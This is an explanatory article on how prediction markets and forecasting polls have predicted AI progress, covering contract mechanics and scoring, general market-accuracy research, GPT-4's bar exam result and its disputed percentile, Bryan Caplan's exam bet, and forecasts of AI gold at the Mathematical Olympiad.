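# Prediction markets on AI capabilities: how well they forecast AI progress

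## How a contract on an AI capability works and how to score it

A prediction market is an exchange where people buy and sell contracts that pay a fixed sum if a stated event happens. Most of the money is in sport, elections and cryptocurrency prices, but the exchanges also list contracts on artificial intelligence, such as whether a system will reach a given score on a test by a given date, which company will have the top-ranked model at the end of the month, or when a laboratory will release its next model. The price moves between 0 and 100 cents, and people read it as a probability. Other websites collect probabilities on the same kinds of question without trading. They work differently from exchanges, which matters for judging how well either has forecast AI progress, but commentators often call both "the markets".

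### From listing to payout

One contract on Polymarket, an exchange that runs on cryptocurrency, asked whether an AI model would score 90% or more on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems run by the research organisation Epoch AI. The deadline was 11:59 pm Eastern Time on December 31, 2025. According to Struct, a site that tracks trades, the rules made information from Epoch AI the primary source for deciding the outcome and allowed a consensus of credible reporting as a second source. The contract drew 365 traders, who made 1,912 trades worth $191,000.

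Traders on such an exchange bet against each other rather than a bookmaker. Someone who buys Yes at 40 cents and someone who buys No at 60 cents together put up the dollar that one of them will collect. Either can sell to a third person before the deadline, and most price movement comes from people doing that as news arrives.

On Polymarket, anyone can propose a contract's outcome by posting a bond, typically $750. Anyone else then has two hours to object by posting the same amount. If nobody objects, the proposal stands, the proposer gets the bond back with a reward, each winning contract pays $1, and the losing ones become worthless. If someone objects, a second round of proposing begins. A second objection sends the question to holders of the cryptocurrency token UMA, who debate it for a day or two and then vote over about 48 hours. A proposer who is wrong or too early loses the whole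 bond.

### Reading 40 cents as 40%

Suppose Yes trades at 40 cents. A trader who thinks the true chance is 55% expects a Yes contract to return 55 cents on average, a gain of 15 cents. One who puts the chance at 30% can buy No for 60 cents and expect 70 back on average. Only someone who thinks the chance is about 40% has nothing to gain on either side. Buying Yes pushes its price up and buying No pushes it down, so the price settles where the money on the two sides balances.

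The price where trading settles is only roughly a probability. It gives more weight to traders who stake more, and they don't necessarily know more. Contracts with distant deadlines also tie up traders' money for longer, which distorts their prices. And there is usually a gap between the highest price buyers offer and the lowest price sellers ask. If those are 37 and 43 cents, analysts take the midpoint, 40, but a trader who believes the probability is 55% has to pay 43 cents and expects to gain 12.

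The size of the market also matters. Suppose only 100 contracts are on offer at 43 cents and the next seller wants 55. The trader can expect to make $12 in total from being better informed, because buying more at 55 cents would add no expected profit. Few people will spend an afternoon studying a mathematics benchmark for $12, so the price may stay wrong. Liquidity is the amount that people can buy or sell without moving the price much, and a lack of it is the most common reason to distrust a price.

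### Real money, play money and no money

Polymarket's main competitor is Kalshi, a New York exchange supervised by the US derivatives regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission. Both use real money. Manifold uses mana, a play currency that users cannot convert to cash. The company gives new users 1,000 mana and argues that prestige and the pleasure of trading well are enough incentive. Metaculus, the site people quote most often on AI timelines, has no trading and says it is not a prediction market. Its users enter probabilities, and it publishes the median, giving recent forecasts more weight. This makes it a forecasting poll. Surveys of experts are also forecasting polls, but they usually question participants only once or a few times.

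| Forecast | What participants put up | What the published number is | Who settles the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polymarket | Money | A price | Whoever proposes an outcome; token holders after two objections |
| Kalshi | Money | A price | The exchange, using a source named in advance |
| Manifold | Play money | A price | The user who wrote the question; moderators can overrule |
| Metaculus | A reputation score | A weighted median | The site's administrators |
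| Expert survey | Usually nothing | A mean or median | The researchers who ran it |

The payout on a Kalshi contract depends heavily on the wording of its terms. The *TOPMODEL* contract pays on the model that ranks first on the Chatbot Arena leaderboard, which ranks models by users' votes between their answers, at exactly 10:00 am Eastern Time on the stated date. If two models tie on rank, the higher score wins, then the larger number of votes, then the earlier release. The *CODINGMODEL* contract uses a different leaderboard and splits the $1 payout in a tie. If three companies tie for first, Yes on each of them pays 33 cents and No pays 67. The price of that contract therefore includes the value of a share in a possible tie, so it isn't exactly the probability of coming first.

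A contract's terms can also differ from what its headline suggests. Kalshi's *IMOAI* contract pays only if somebody wins the IMO Grand Challenge or the AIMO Prize, though it looks like a bet on AI at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the annual contest for school students. A system could reach a gold-medal score at the olympiad and holders of Yes could still receive nothing.

When a contract's terms don't settle the outcome, someone has to use discretion. Kalshi's rulebook lets the exchange set a "fair payout allocation" if it cannot determine the outcome. The best-known example comes from outside AI. Before the 2026 Super Bowl, about $57 million changed hands on whether the rapper Cardi B would perform at half-time, and she then danced in the background without a microphone. According to the law firm Steptoe, Polymarket paid Yes in full, while Kalshi froze trading and settled at the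 last price, 26 cents for Yes and 74 cents for No. Anyone scoring the two exchanges would have to mark the same Yes forecast as right on Polymarket and undecided on Kalshi.

Each way of settling a contract has its own weakness. In *Mantic Monday* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander, who has long argued for prediction markets, describes the only real breakdown he knows of in Polymarket's token vote. Traders holding Yes on a minerals deal between the US and Ukraine waited until Polymarket's staff were out of the office and few token holders were voting, then pressed for a Yes on an agreement that the voters had already judged incomplete. On Manifold, the person who writes a question decides the answer and may also bet on it. Metaculus administrators can declare a question ambiguous, or annul it when events overturn one of its assumptions. Metaculus does not score those questions, so its track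 record doesn't show whether the crowd was right in spirit about an AI question that was thrown out for bad wording.

### Calibration and the Brier score

A forecaster is well calibrated if events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Checking this takes many questions, because you have to gather every forecast near 70%, count how many came true, and repeat for 10%, 20% and so on. The other common measure, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no), averaged over questions. Lower is better. The three invented forecasts below are too few to check calibration, but they show how the Brier score works.

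| Question | Forecast | Outcome | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model passes 50% on a benchmark by June | 0.80 | Yes (1) | 0.04 |
| Company A leads the leaderboard on June 30 | 0.40 | No (0) | 0.16 |
| A model passes 90% on the same benchmark by June | 0.10 | No (0) | 0.01 |

The average is 0.07. Forecasting 50% on every question would have scored 0.25. But if a model had passed 90%, the last error would have been 0.81 and the average about 0.34, worse than forecasting 50% every time. One confident miss can greatly raise the average when there are few forecasts, and most forecasting records on AI are short.

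A forecaster can be well calibrated without being able to tell likely events from unlikely ones. If 30% of a set of questions come out Yes, a forecaster who answers 30% every time is perfectly calibrated. That forecaster gets a Brier score of 0.21, where lower scores are better, and someone who can separate the likely events from the unlikely ones gets a lower score.

Brier scores for AI forecasts are not comparable across different sets of questions, since everyone scores well on a set full of near-certainties. The outcomes of AI questions also tend to be correlated. A single strong model release can settle a dozen contracts on a dozen benchmarks in one week, so a hundred resolved contracts may provide only a handful of independent tests.

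### Two baselines and three tests

A market's score has to be compared with a baseline. The simplest is "no change", the forecast that whatever holds today will still hold at the deadline. The company that leads the table will still lead it, and no model will have passed a threshold that none has passed yet. For threshold contracts, this is a forecast of 0%, and its Brier score equals the share of contracts that resolve Yes. This baseline is easy to beat when progress is fast, but it can be very hard to beat a week before a deadline.

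Trend extrapolation, which continues the past rate of change, is the more serious baseline. If the best score on a benchmark was 20% in January and 35% in July, it rose 2.5 points a month and would reach 50% the following January. To turn this into a probability, the forecaster also needs to know how far such projections usually miss. If the typical miss (one standard deviation) is 10 points and the misses follow a bell curve, a contract on reaching 55% by that January has about a 31% chance of paying out, and a contract on reaching 70% has about a 2% chance. Straight lines fail near the top of the scale, where scores have to flatten, and an S-shaped curve does better there. Either method takes a few minutes and costs nothing. A real-money market should do better than both, if only because its traders can make the same projections.

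A useful forecast has to pass three tests. First, it must beat both baselines. Second, it must come early enough to act on. A price that rises to 95% an hour after a laboratory publishes its results is accurate but too late to be useful. Third, it must predict an event that tracks the progress people care about. An early, correct forecast about a leaderboard doesn't help a school, a company or a legislature if the leaderboard measures little of what the models can do.

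### How accurate markets are in general

Most of what researchers know about the accuracy of prediction markets comes from elections. The most quoted result concerns the Iowa Electronic Markets, a small academic exchange. *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (2026) reports that Berg and colleagues compared the exchange's prices with 964 polls over five US presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 and found the market closer to the result 74% of the time. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a poll records how people would vote today and does not try to forecast the result. The political scientist Christopher Wlezien calls such comparisons "kind of silly" in Undark's *Prediction Markets Aren’t Likely to Replace Polling*, and his own historical analysis of 2012 found election markets no better than polls once statistical polling had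 begun.

A fairer test of prediction markets compares them with models that turn polls into probabilities. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) does this for Kalshi and Polymarket in the 2024 US elections. Every market-based forecast of the national presidential race was more accurate than every poll-based one, and Kalshi also beat the models in the state and Senate races. The House of Representatives was an exception. On control of the chamber, a trader who trusted the FiveThirtyEight model would have earned 32 cents per dollar staked against Kalshi's prices and 40 cents against Polymarket's. Kalshi's markets on individual House districts, which ran for only six days and drew little money, were also less accurate. Contracts on AI benchmarks look more like these district markets than the presidential ones. The evidence also comes from a single election,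 in which one national swing could make many state forecasts right or wrong together.

The clearest figures comparing prediction markets with forecasting polls come from psychology and the other social sciences, where researchers asked participants to predict which published findings would hold up when the experiment was repeated. *Predicting replicability* (2021) pools four such projects. If a final price of 50 cents or more counts as a prediction of success, the markets were right on 75 of 103 studies (73%) and the surveys on 68 (66%), a modest lead for the markets. Market prices were also further from 50% than the average survey answer was.

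That last detail probably explains a good deal. If ten people each hold a different piece of evidence and each says 70%, their average is still 70%, though all the evidence together would justify a higher probability. Traders can push a price past the average opinion, and statisticians can make the same correction to a poll with a formula. The literature review in *Information Aggregation with Costly Information Acquisition* (2024) cites work from 2019 in which markets beat the simple mean of a forecasting poll, but polls beat markets once researchers transformed the combined forecasts or let forecasters work in teams. So the money behind a Polymarket price on AI is not enough reason to assume that the price is better than a Metaculus median.

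In the same paper's model, a market always outperforms a poll in which everyone gives one figure at the same time, because traders learn from each other's earlier trades. Such a poll is a fair model of a one-off survey of experts, but less so of Metaculus, where users can see the crowd's figure and revise their own, which gives them much of the same benefit.

None of this evidence is specific to AI. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) breaks down the calibration of Kalshi and Polymarket by subject, which is the right approach, but it has no category for AI. Its categories are sports, politics, cryptocurrency, finance, weather, entertainment and "Other", which includes technology launches along with celebrity events and memes. "Other" contains 42.5% of Polymarket's markets.

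An essay in Asterisk (2026) is the largest analysis of serious questions on their own. Its author built Google's current internal prediction market, was later chief technology officer of Metaculus, and now runs FutureSearch, which sells AI forecasters that compete with the crowds he is assessing. He started with about 194,000 markets on Kalshi and Polymarket from January 2024 to early March 2026, and removed those on sport, cryptocurrency prices, entertainment and similar subjects, which left 13,500. He then used his company's tools to select 6,797 that might be useful to somebody, of which 5,703 had already settled. He scored prices 7, 30 and 90 days before settlement.

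He found that higher trading volume was associated with greater accuracy only in markets that lasted at least 90 days, about a quarter of the sample. In shorter markets, the link was not statistically significant. He suggests that large short-lived markets may attract people who know little, or that a few large bettors may supply most of the money. Accuracy on the useful questions improved until early 2025 but not since, while the median size of a useful market fell from $81,000 around the 2024 election to $42,000. He could not compare the real-money exchanges with Manifold or Metaculus because too few of their questions overlapped. That gap matters a great deal for AI, because much of the longer forecasting record comes from sites that don't use real money.

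### The case for markets, and the doubts

Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945, before any of these exchanges existed, that prices combine knowledge scattered among people whom no planner could consult. David Rothschild, an economist at Microsoft Research, told Undark that betting gives people a reason to look for information, and that a few well-informed traders can correct the price no matter how many uninformed ones are trading. Rajiv Sethi of Barnard College adds that markets are most valuable "when we’re in uncharted waters and history is not a good guide", which is how many people would describe AI. Alexander, in his *Prediction Market FAQ*, advises readers who cannot tell which expert to believe to trust a prediction market over any of them. As with the 40-cent contract, if an expert reliably knew better than the price, that expert, or anyone who listened, could profit by trading.

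*Asking Better Questions* (Dardaman and Gupta, 2023) argues that public prediction markets and forecasting polls would give policymakers early, checkable estimates of AI progress. According to the paper, new AI abilities keep catching governments and companies unprepared, including the companies that build the systems, and the experts they consult are known for speaking well but have no scored record of accuracy. The paper offers no evidence that markets or polls had provided such an estimate for any particular AI result.

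Rothschild and Sethi also studied nearly 300,000 transactions from the 2012 US presidential race on Intrade, an Irish exchange that has since closed. They found that prices leaned towards the views of the traders with the most money, who were not necessarily the best informed. One unidentified trader placed a third of all the bets on Mitt Romney and lost almost $4 million. A single trader would need far less money to move the price of a contract with 365 traders.

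Thin trading has also hurt forecasts. According to Asterisk, Kalshi listed weekly contracts on Covid-19 cases in 2021, the kind of question that advocates of prediction markets had asked for, but they drew only about $8,000 each. One on whether German cases would pass 35,000 stood at 3% a week before the Omicron variant hit, and it resolved Yes.

It is also unclear whether accurate prices change anything. In *Mantic Monday*, Alexander writes that exchanges now handle billions of dollars a month and that their prices are probably about as good as existing knowledge allows, but that the revolution he once predicted has not come. One of his explanations is that the exchanges list the wrong questions. He says the questions that important disagreements depend on, such as whether the AI bubble will pop and whether scaling leads to general AI, are too distant, too conditional or too hard to settle.

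The Asterisk essay sorts the possible benefits of markets into monitoring risks, interpreting news, planning around policy, holding leaders to their claims, and producing new information. It finds supply and demand in balance only for monitoring risks, mostly wars. It places AI under new information, where the author finds a few dozen markets with $25 million in volume, plenty of people who would want good answers, and contracts "too low-quality to be useful to anyone making a decision". His main example is Kalshi's weekly contract on the best AI. He says it covers too short a time to plan around and relies on the Arena vote, which AI experts do not find credible. He criticizes the choice of questions but gives no separate accuracy score for the AI markets, so the accuracy of their prices has to be judged from individual cases.

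## The bar exam

GPT-4's pass on the American bar exam in March 2023 is one of the best-known results in AI. The exam seems well suited to a prediction market, because it has published pass marks and people who know nothing about AI understand what passing means. But there is no sign of a well-traded market on it from before the result, so there is no market price to compare with the outcome. The closest substitutes are a forecast by two researchers in law and computing and a public bet about economics exams.

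### The exam and its pass marks

Most US states use the Uniform Bar Exam to decide who may practise law. The National Conference of Bar Examiners writes the exam, which takes 12 hours over two days. Candidates usually sit it after seven years of higher education, and about one in five fail the first time. *GPT-4 passes the bar exam* (Katz, Bommarito and colleagues, 2024) describes its three parts.

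| Part | Tasks | Time | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 200 questions | 6 hours | 200 |
| Essays | 6 questions | 3 hours | 120 |
| Practical tasks | 2 assignments | 3 hours | 80 |

In the practical part, candidates get a file of facts and a small library of legal material and write the kind of memo a junior lawyer might. Candidates generally don't need a minimum score on any one part, so a strong multiple-choice score can make up for weak essays. Each state sets its own pass mark. When GPT-4 took the test, the pass marks ran from 260 in Alabama and Minnesota to 273 in Arizona. New York's was 266, and the most common was 270.

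### A forecast from December 2022

*GPT Takes the Bar Exam* (Bommarito and Katz, 2022) tested GPT-3.5, then one of OpenAI's newest models, on multiple-choice questions from a practice exam bought from the examiners. Across 107 sample exams with different prompts and settings, the model did best when asked to rank its top three answers. Its first choice was then right 50.3% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing and an average of 68% for students. In many states, about 60% is enough to pass if the written parts go equally well. GPT-3.5 almost matched students on evidence (63% against 65%) but was far behind on criminal law (35% against 71%).

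The model's top two choices included the right answer 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Bommarito and Katz thought this suggested that many of its errors came from tricky wording, not only from missing legal knowledge. They wrote that it was "quite possible" a model would pass the bar "within the next 0-18 months".

It took three months. The forecast was right and early, but it came without a probability, so nobody can give it a Brier score. It also drew partly on what the two had heard about GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. Most traders would not have had that information.

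Extrapolating the trend would have done worse. Katz and colleagues later ran a series of OpenAI models on a newer practice paper. GPT-3, which they date to 2020, scored 34.2%, and an early version of ChatGPT, launched in November 2022, scored 49.2%. A straight line through those two scores reaches 60% in the second half of 2024. It gives about 51% for March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4, which scored 75.7%. OpenAI kept retuning GPT-3 after its release, so the line could fairly start in early 2022 instead. It would then reach 60% in mid-2023 but still give only about 55% for March.

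### GPT-4's 297 points

OpenAI launched GPT-4 on March 14, 2023, and announced that it had passed a simulated bar exam with a score around the top 10% of test takers. Katz and colleagues, who had run the test with OpenAI, released their paper the next day. They scored GPT-4 at 157 points for multiple choice, 84 for the essays and 56 for the practical tasks. Its total of 297 was above every state's pass mark, while ChatGPT's total was 213.

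A program marked the multiple-choice answers. For the written parts, the researchers gave the model questions from the July 2022 exam, one sub-question at a time. Two of the researchers, a law professor and a licensed attorney, compared its answers with good answers that state bars had published and agreed on marks. They gave it an average of 4.2 out of 6 on both written parts, where 4 is generally a pass. Its worst answers included one on dividing the assets of an invalid trust and one on a property rule that law students also find very hard. OpenAI checked its training data for the exam questions and reported that they were not there.

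GPT-4's pass depended on its written marks more than you would guess from its total of 297. It scored 157 points on multiple choice, so it needed between 103 and 116 of the other 200 points, depending on the state, and its graders gave it 140. ChatGPT's written answers had earned 97. With that mark, GPT-4 would have totaled 254 and failed everywhere.

The main critique of the result is Eric Martínez's *Re-Evaluating GPT-4's Bar Exam Performance*. Martínez points out that the two graders do not report using a rubric or having any training in bar grading, and that they did not mark blind at first. Official graders first practise on 30 sample essays until their marks agree. Katz and colleagues did send selected answers to other lawyers, who gave marks at least as high. Martínez accepts that the marks would have to be wildly wrong to turn the pass into a fail.

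Martínez also reran the multiple-choice part 50 times, and GPT-4 averaged 75.6%, almost exactly the original figure. *Caveat Lector* (2024), a paper on language models in legal practice, is therefore right only about the written parts when it says that nobody had replicated GPT-4's pass. The prompt also affected the score. GPT-4 scored 70.9% when Martínez simply asked it to answer each question and 79.5% when he added worked examples, a gap of about 14 points on the exam's own scale.

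### How the 90th percentile became the 45th

The claim that GPT-4 had beaten 90% of test takers was less well supported than the claim that it had passed. The bar examiners publish no percentiles for the exam, and OpenAI named no source for its figure. Martínez found that the figure matched a chart from the February 2019 exam in Illinois, where a score of 300 is at the 90th percentile. Most people who take the exam in February have already failed it in July. In Illinois in February 2021, 426 of the 710 candidates were repeating it. On the Illinois chart for July, GPT-4's score is at about the 68th percentile.

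Even in July, about 23% of candidates nationally are repeating the exam, so Martínez estimated how GPT-4 compared with people taking it for the first time. First-timers average 143.8 on the multiple-choice half. The examiners scale the written half to match, which gives a mean of 287.6 for the whole exam. He assumed that scores follow a bell curve and worked out its width from New York's pass rate. If *x* is the pass mark, *μ* the mean and *z* the number of standard deviations from the mean that corresponds to the share who failed, the standard deviation is

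σ = (*x* − *μ*) / *z*

The percentiles he reports imply a standard deviation of about 35 points. On that curve, GPT-4's score is at the 62nd percentile.

To compare GPT-4 with qualified attorneys, he removed everyone who scored below 270. Of 100 first-time takers, about 31 score below 270 and fail, and the other 69 pass. GPT-4 outscores 62 of the 100, including all 31 who fail. The other 31 it outscores are 45% of the 69 who pass.

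| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Written parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates, Illinois | 90th | 95th | 69th |
| July candidates, Illinois | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| Those who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

Martínez's abstract gives the whole-exam percentile in the last group as 48th instead of 45th, but in his own results 48th is the percentile for a score of 300. *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* (2025), a later paper on training models for the exam, uses 45th.

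These estimates depend on the bell curve and on one state's pass rate. The figures for the separate parts also assume that anyone who did badly on one part failed the whole exam, which Martínez admits is implausible. All the estimates assume the written marks are accurate. If those were 9 points too high, GPT-4's written score would fall from the 48th to the 31st percentile of July candidates. A contract on finishing in the top 10% would have had no official source to settle it, although one on passing would not have depended on these assumptions.

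### What the crowd was forecasting instead

Neither Manifold nor Metaculus seems to have had a question on the bar exam before GPT-4. Polymarket and Kalshi may also have had none, and there may have been none on any site about a medical or accounting exam, but this is less certain. No opening dates, prices or trader numbers have been found for any such question.

Traders were interested in GPT-4 all the same. *Chat GPT-4 is already here!!*, a review by a Manifold employee, covers markets on its release date, on whether experts would call it sentient, and on whether it would solve the "Monty Fall" problem. In this version of the Monty Hall game-show puzzle, the host opens a door by accident, so switching doors no longer helps. The Monty Fall market was one of Manifold's most popular, and its price rose steadily towards Yes, but GPT-4 got the answer wrong.

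The traders had reason to be confident. Microsoft's Bing chatbot had already solved the puzzle in one of its modes, and they expected GPT-4 to be stronger. In fact, Bing was already running GPT-4. One reader of the review found that if he asked GPT-4 whether it was sure, its second answer was right every time. The market depended on how the model would answer one prompt, which is harder to predict than its general ability.

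The closest published forecast about an AI taking an exam came later, from a forecasting poll. Metaculus's *Forecast 2025 With Future Perfect* asked whether an AI system would do "credibly well" on a full maths SAT, the US college-entrance test, by 2025. The 394 forecasters gave this a 70% chance. At the end of December 2024, the question had closed but Metaculus had not yet resolved it. Metaculus's question on general AI also includes an exam as one of its conditions.

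### One contract, several possible payouts

Suppose an exchange had listed this contract in December 2022: "Pays $1 if an AI passes the bar exam by June 30, 2023." GPT-4's reported score of 297 on a simulated bar exam was public before the deadline, but holders of Yes could still have lost if the exchange had decided that a simulated exam didn't count.

| What the wording leaves open | Reading that pays Yes | Reading that pays No |
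|---|---|---|
| Which sitting counts | A simulation using past questions | Only an official sitting, which GPT-4 never took |
| Who grades the essays | The researchers who ran the test | Only trained bar graders, who never marked its answers |
| Which state's pass mark | Any of them, since 297 beats them all | None for GPT-4 |
| Whose report counts | OpenAI's announcement on March 14 | Only a journal article, which appeared in April 2024 |

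The choice of state would have mattered for a weaker model, because a score of 267 would have passed in New York but failed in the many states that require 270. The contract also doesn't specify whether the multiple-choice part alone would be enough, which prompts the testers may use, or how many attempts the model gets.

A contract on GPT-3.5 passing the German medical licensing exam would also have resolved Yes or No depending on the sitting. *Comparison of the Performance of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4* tested the two models on three sittings of the exam, where the pass mark is generally 60%. GPT-3.5 averaged 58% but scored 61% in April 2022, while GPT-4 averaged 85% and passed all three. *Comparing and assessing four AI chatbots' competence in economics* cites a 2023 study in which GPT-4 also exceeded the pass mark on the US medical licensing exam. Bommarito and Katz's group had already built a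 test from the practical tasks in the US accountancy exam, so a contract on that exam could have used similar evidence.

A better bar-exam contract would name a score, such as 270, and require a complete set of questions that the examiners released after the model's training ended. It would also require at least two experienced bar graders to mark the written answers without knowing who wrote them. But somebody would have to organise and pay for that test. If nobody did, the contract would resolve to No at the deadline even if a model could have passed easily.

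*Long list of AI questions*, a collection of possible forecasting questions, suggests instead using a resolution council, a panel that decides the outcome when the rules alone cannot. The panel would probably have ruled Yes on GPT-4. Traders would then be betting partly on the panel's judgement, but that seems a smaller problem than a contract resolving No because nobody hired graders.

### Caplan's bet against AI

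Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University, makes public bets with people he disagrees with. By March 2024 he had made more than 20 and had not lost any, according to Metaculus' *The Bryan Caplan Collection* (2024). In January 2023 he made one about AI and exams. ChatGPT had just got a D on his labour economics midterm, and he thought the excitement about AI was close to mass hysteria. He argued from a base rate, writing that at least 95% of new technologies deliver far less than promised.

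Matthew Barnett, who studied AI trends at Epoch AI, took the other side of Caplan's bet. Caplan's *AI Bet!* sets out the terms. By January 30, 2029, Caplan will give his six most recent midterms to an AI of Barnett's choice, which gets one attempt at each. He will grade its answers as he would a student's. If it gets an A or A- on at least five of the six, Barnett wins $500. Otherwise, Caplan keeps the $500 Barnett paid in advance. Because Caplan writes and grades the exams and has money on the result, Barnett can appeal to another economist, Alex Tabarrok, who can throw out an exam.

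Two months later, GPT-4 came out, and a reader gave it the midterm on which ChatGPT had gotten a D. Caplan gave it 73 out of 100, which would have been the fourth-highest score in the class; 60 was enough for an A (*GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*). Barnett graded the exam separately and also gave it an A, but he was not yet sure that GPT-4 could win him the bet (*GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A*).

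Caplan wrote that he would not have been surprised by a C that year, a B in three years, and an even mix of As and Bs by 2029. If each of six exams has a 50% chance of an A, the chance of at least five As is 7 in 64, or about 11%. The true figure would be somewhat higher, because a model that does well on one exam will probably do well on the others. After seeing the 73, Caplan wrote that "base rates have clearly failed me" and put his chance of winning at 10–15%, roughly the reverse of the odds his earlier forecast implied.

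Caplan wondered whether his blog post about the first exam had been in GPT-4's training data. Friends assured him that it had not, but he gave GPT-4 a new exam anyway. *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A* (Caplan, 2023) reported on April 3 that GPT-4 scored 74 out of 90, with an A starting at 50.

The first exam also had two questions on what a named economist had argued, where a model trained on much of the internet has an advantage. GPT-4 got full marks on both. Without those questions it scored 53 out of 80, or 66%, which is still an A. Its lowest score, 3 out of 10, was on a question about applying supply and demand to the licensing of car mechanics.

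Another economist's exam gave a very different result. *GPT-4 Fails Economics* reports that GPT-4 scored 4 out of 90 on questions from recent finals in a second-year course at the University of Rochester. ChatGPT had scored zero. A question on whether AI would get an A in economics could have resolved either way in the same month, depending on which professor's exam it used.

Caplan did not concede in spring 2023, and the terms give him until January 2029. In late February 2025, a play-money market on the bet gave him a 7% chance of winning, according to the list of related questions beside Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*. That is close to his own estimate from two years earlier, so it is little evidence of whether traders could have foreseen GPT-4's first A. In October 2024, the median forecast in Metaculus' *When will Bryan Caplan first announce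 that he lost a bet?* (2020) was January 2025, but that poll had only 34 forecasters and covered all his bets.

Caplan's base rate works much like the "no change" baseline. A commenter on his original post objected that anyone who relies on base rates will be right 95% of the time but will miss every technology that matters until it is obvious.

### From passing the exam to doing the job

Another reader of that post did not want the bet because passing exams has no economic value, and would have preferred one on something that people pay for, such as marketing copy. The same objection applies to the bar exam, and Martínez makes it in detail. The exam covers general legal principles, not the law of any particular state, and answering multiple-choice questions is not part of a lawyer's job. Human candidates also take it without books, while a model has trained on a huge amount of legal text.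 *AI and the Bar Exam*, published in the examiners' own magazine, The Bar Examiner, calls it surprising that GPT-4 did not get a perfect score.

A human candidate who passes the bar exam also has three years of law school and other abilities, such as dealing with a client or noticing that a document is missing. The exam doesn't test most of these because examiners can usually assume that human candidates have them, but nobody can assume that a model does. *Caveat Lector* calls GPT-4's performance impressive but says that a single pass gives limited insight into how it would handle real legal problems.

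The written parts are closer to legal work, but the evidence from them is mixed. Martínez estimates that GPT-4's written score was only at the 15th percentile of those who passed. But GPT-4 did about as well on the practical tasks as on the essays. Katz and colleagues had expected the practical tasks to be harder for it, because they require candidates to ignore what they know of real law and use only the material in the file. They still recommended that a human check the work of any such system, since GPT-4 could invent sources and misread facts. GPT-4 is a 2023 model, so its weaknesses are a poor guide to what AI systems can do in 2026. Finding that out requires tests on legal work itself, even if a newer model's bar score is available.

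The bar exam still has some value as a forecasting target. Outsiders write the questions and states set the pass marks, so an AI company can't adjust either after seeing its results. People can also compare models with each other and with humans. On the same multiple-choice paper, GPT-3 scored 34.2%, ChatGPT 49.2% and GPT-4 75.7%. And because both sides of a bet agree on the test in advance, the result can change minds. Caplan had dismissed AI progress as hype, but he said he was wrong after a single exam that he had written and graded himself. A contract on the bar exam could have given an early, checkable forecast of how fast language models were improving, though not of when they would replace lawyers.

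## Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad

Forecasts of an AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) are far better documented than forecasts about the bar exam. One play-money market ran for more than three years before the result and drew about 2,900 traders. Countries send teams of six school students to the contest, which has six problems worth 7 points each. Contestants write full proofs for three problems on each of two days, with 4.5 hours per day. The score needed for gold varies with the paper's difficulty, and about one contestant in twelve reaches it.

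### The bet between Christiano and Yudkowsky

The market grew out of an argument between Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two AI safety researchers who disagree about how suddenly powerful AI will arrive. In November 2021 they looked for an earlier event that they could both forecast. Christiano first thought an olympiad gold was well over five years away. He raised his probability after checking past problems and medal scores and finding that a machine could sometimes reach gold without solving the hard problems. Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022) gives his final figures for the olympiads from 2022 to 2025: 8% for gold at any of them, and 4% for solving the hardest problem. Yudkowsky, who spent less time on the question, gave gold at least 16%, and the two staked their credibility rather than money on the outcome.

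Yudkowsky and Christiano took their conditions from the IMO Grand Challenge, a standing challenge to AI researchers. The system had to exist before the contest and work within the contestants' time limits, and partly correct answers would earn nothing. The Grand Challenge also required the system's makers to release it as open source before the first day of the contest. Yudkowsky called that requirement a "foolish little real-world obstacle" and said his 16% probability was for the technical capability existing by the end of 2025. Christiano's 8% was for a system built before the olympiad it was tested on. They never fully reconciled these wordings.

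Both forecasts were low, but others were lower. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, superforecasters gave the event a 2.3% chance and AI experts gave it 8.6%. Christiano thought there was almost no trend to extrapolate, so the bet mostly tested his intuition about a field he had never worked in.

### Prices from 2022 to July 2025

A reader of Christiano's post set up the main market on the bet, Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. A second Manifold market, *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad*, covered only the 2025 contest and had its own rules.

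| When | Main market | Second market | Recent news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2022 | 58%, then 40% | | The market had just opened |
| July 2024 | About 69% | | Google DeepMind's silver-level result |
| January 2025 | 81–85% | | OpenAI's o3 model |
| Spring 2025 | 82% | 77%, then 69% | Poor scores on the US olympiad |
| Late May 2025 | | 51% | Better scores from Google's models |
| Early July 2025 | 45% | 44% | The contest was about to start |
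| Just before OpenAI's claim | About 40% | | |
| Just after it | 93% | | |

The early price was easy to move. One trader alone pushed it from 58% to 40%. He said it was a very good bet, but complained that it would tie up his play money for years.

In July 2024, Google DeepMind announced that its systems AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 had scored 28 out of 42 on that year's problems, one point short of gold. Manifold shows the price rising 20 points beside a link to a leaked report of the result and 30 points beside the announcement. A commentator on the news quoted a price of 69%, so the price had been near 20% if the two rises were consecutive. The systems would not have won the bet even with one more point. According to Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, they solved one problem in minutes but took up to three days on others, and people had first translated the problems into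 a formal language.

The fall in spring 2025 is harder to explain. In late March, a paper reported that leading language models had scored under 5% on the US olympiad, which has the same format and similar difficulty. Earlier models had done well on contests that ask only for a final number, but the US olympiad requires proofs. One trader thought the result should lower the market's estimate a lot, given how keen the site's users were on AI. Another replied that the market also allowed other kinds of AI, such as AlphaProof, which was not purely a language model.

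Results soon improved. By April 2, someone had tested Google's new Gemini 2.5 on the same problems, and it scored about 25%. In May, Google announced that a version called Deep Think had solved one of the medium-hard problems. Yet the second market kept falling, from 69% with 142 traders to 51% with 206 and then 44% with 294. Traders there cited other reasons for doubt. One had heard the mathematician Terence Tao suggest in an interview that AI could not solve the problems in 4.5 hours, and wondered whether Tao had inside information.

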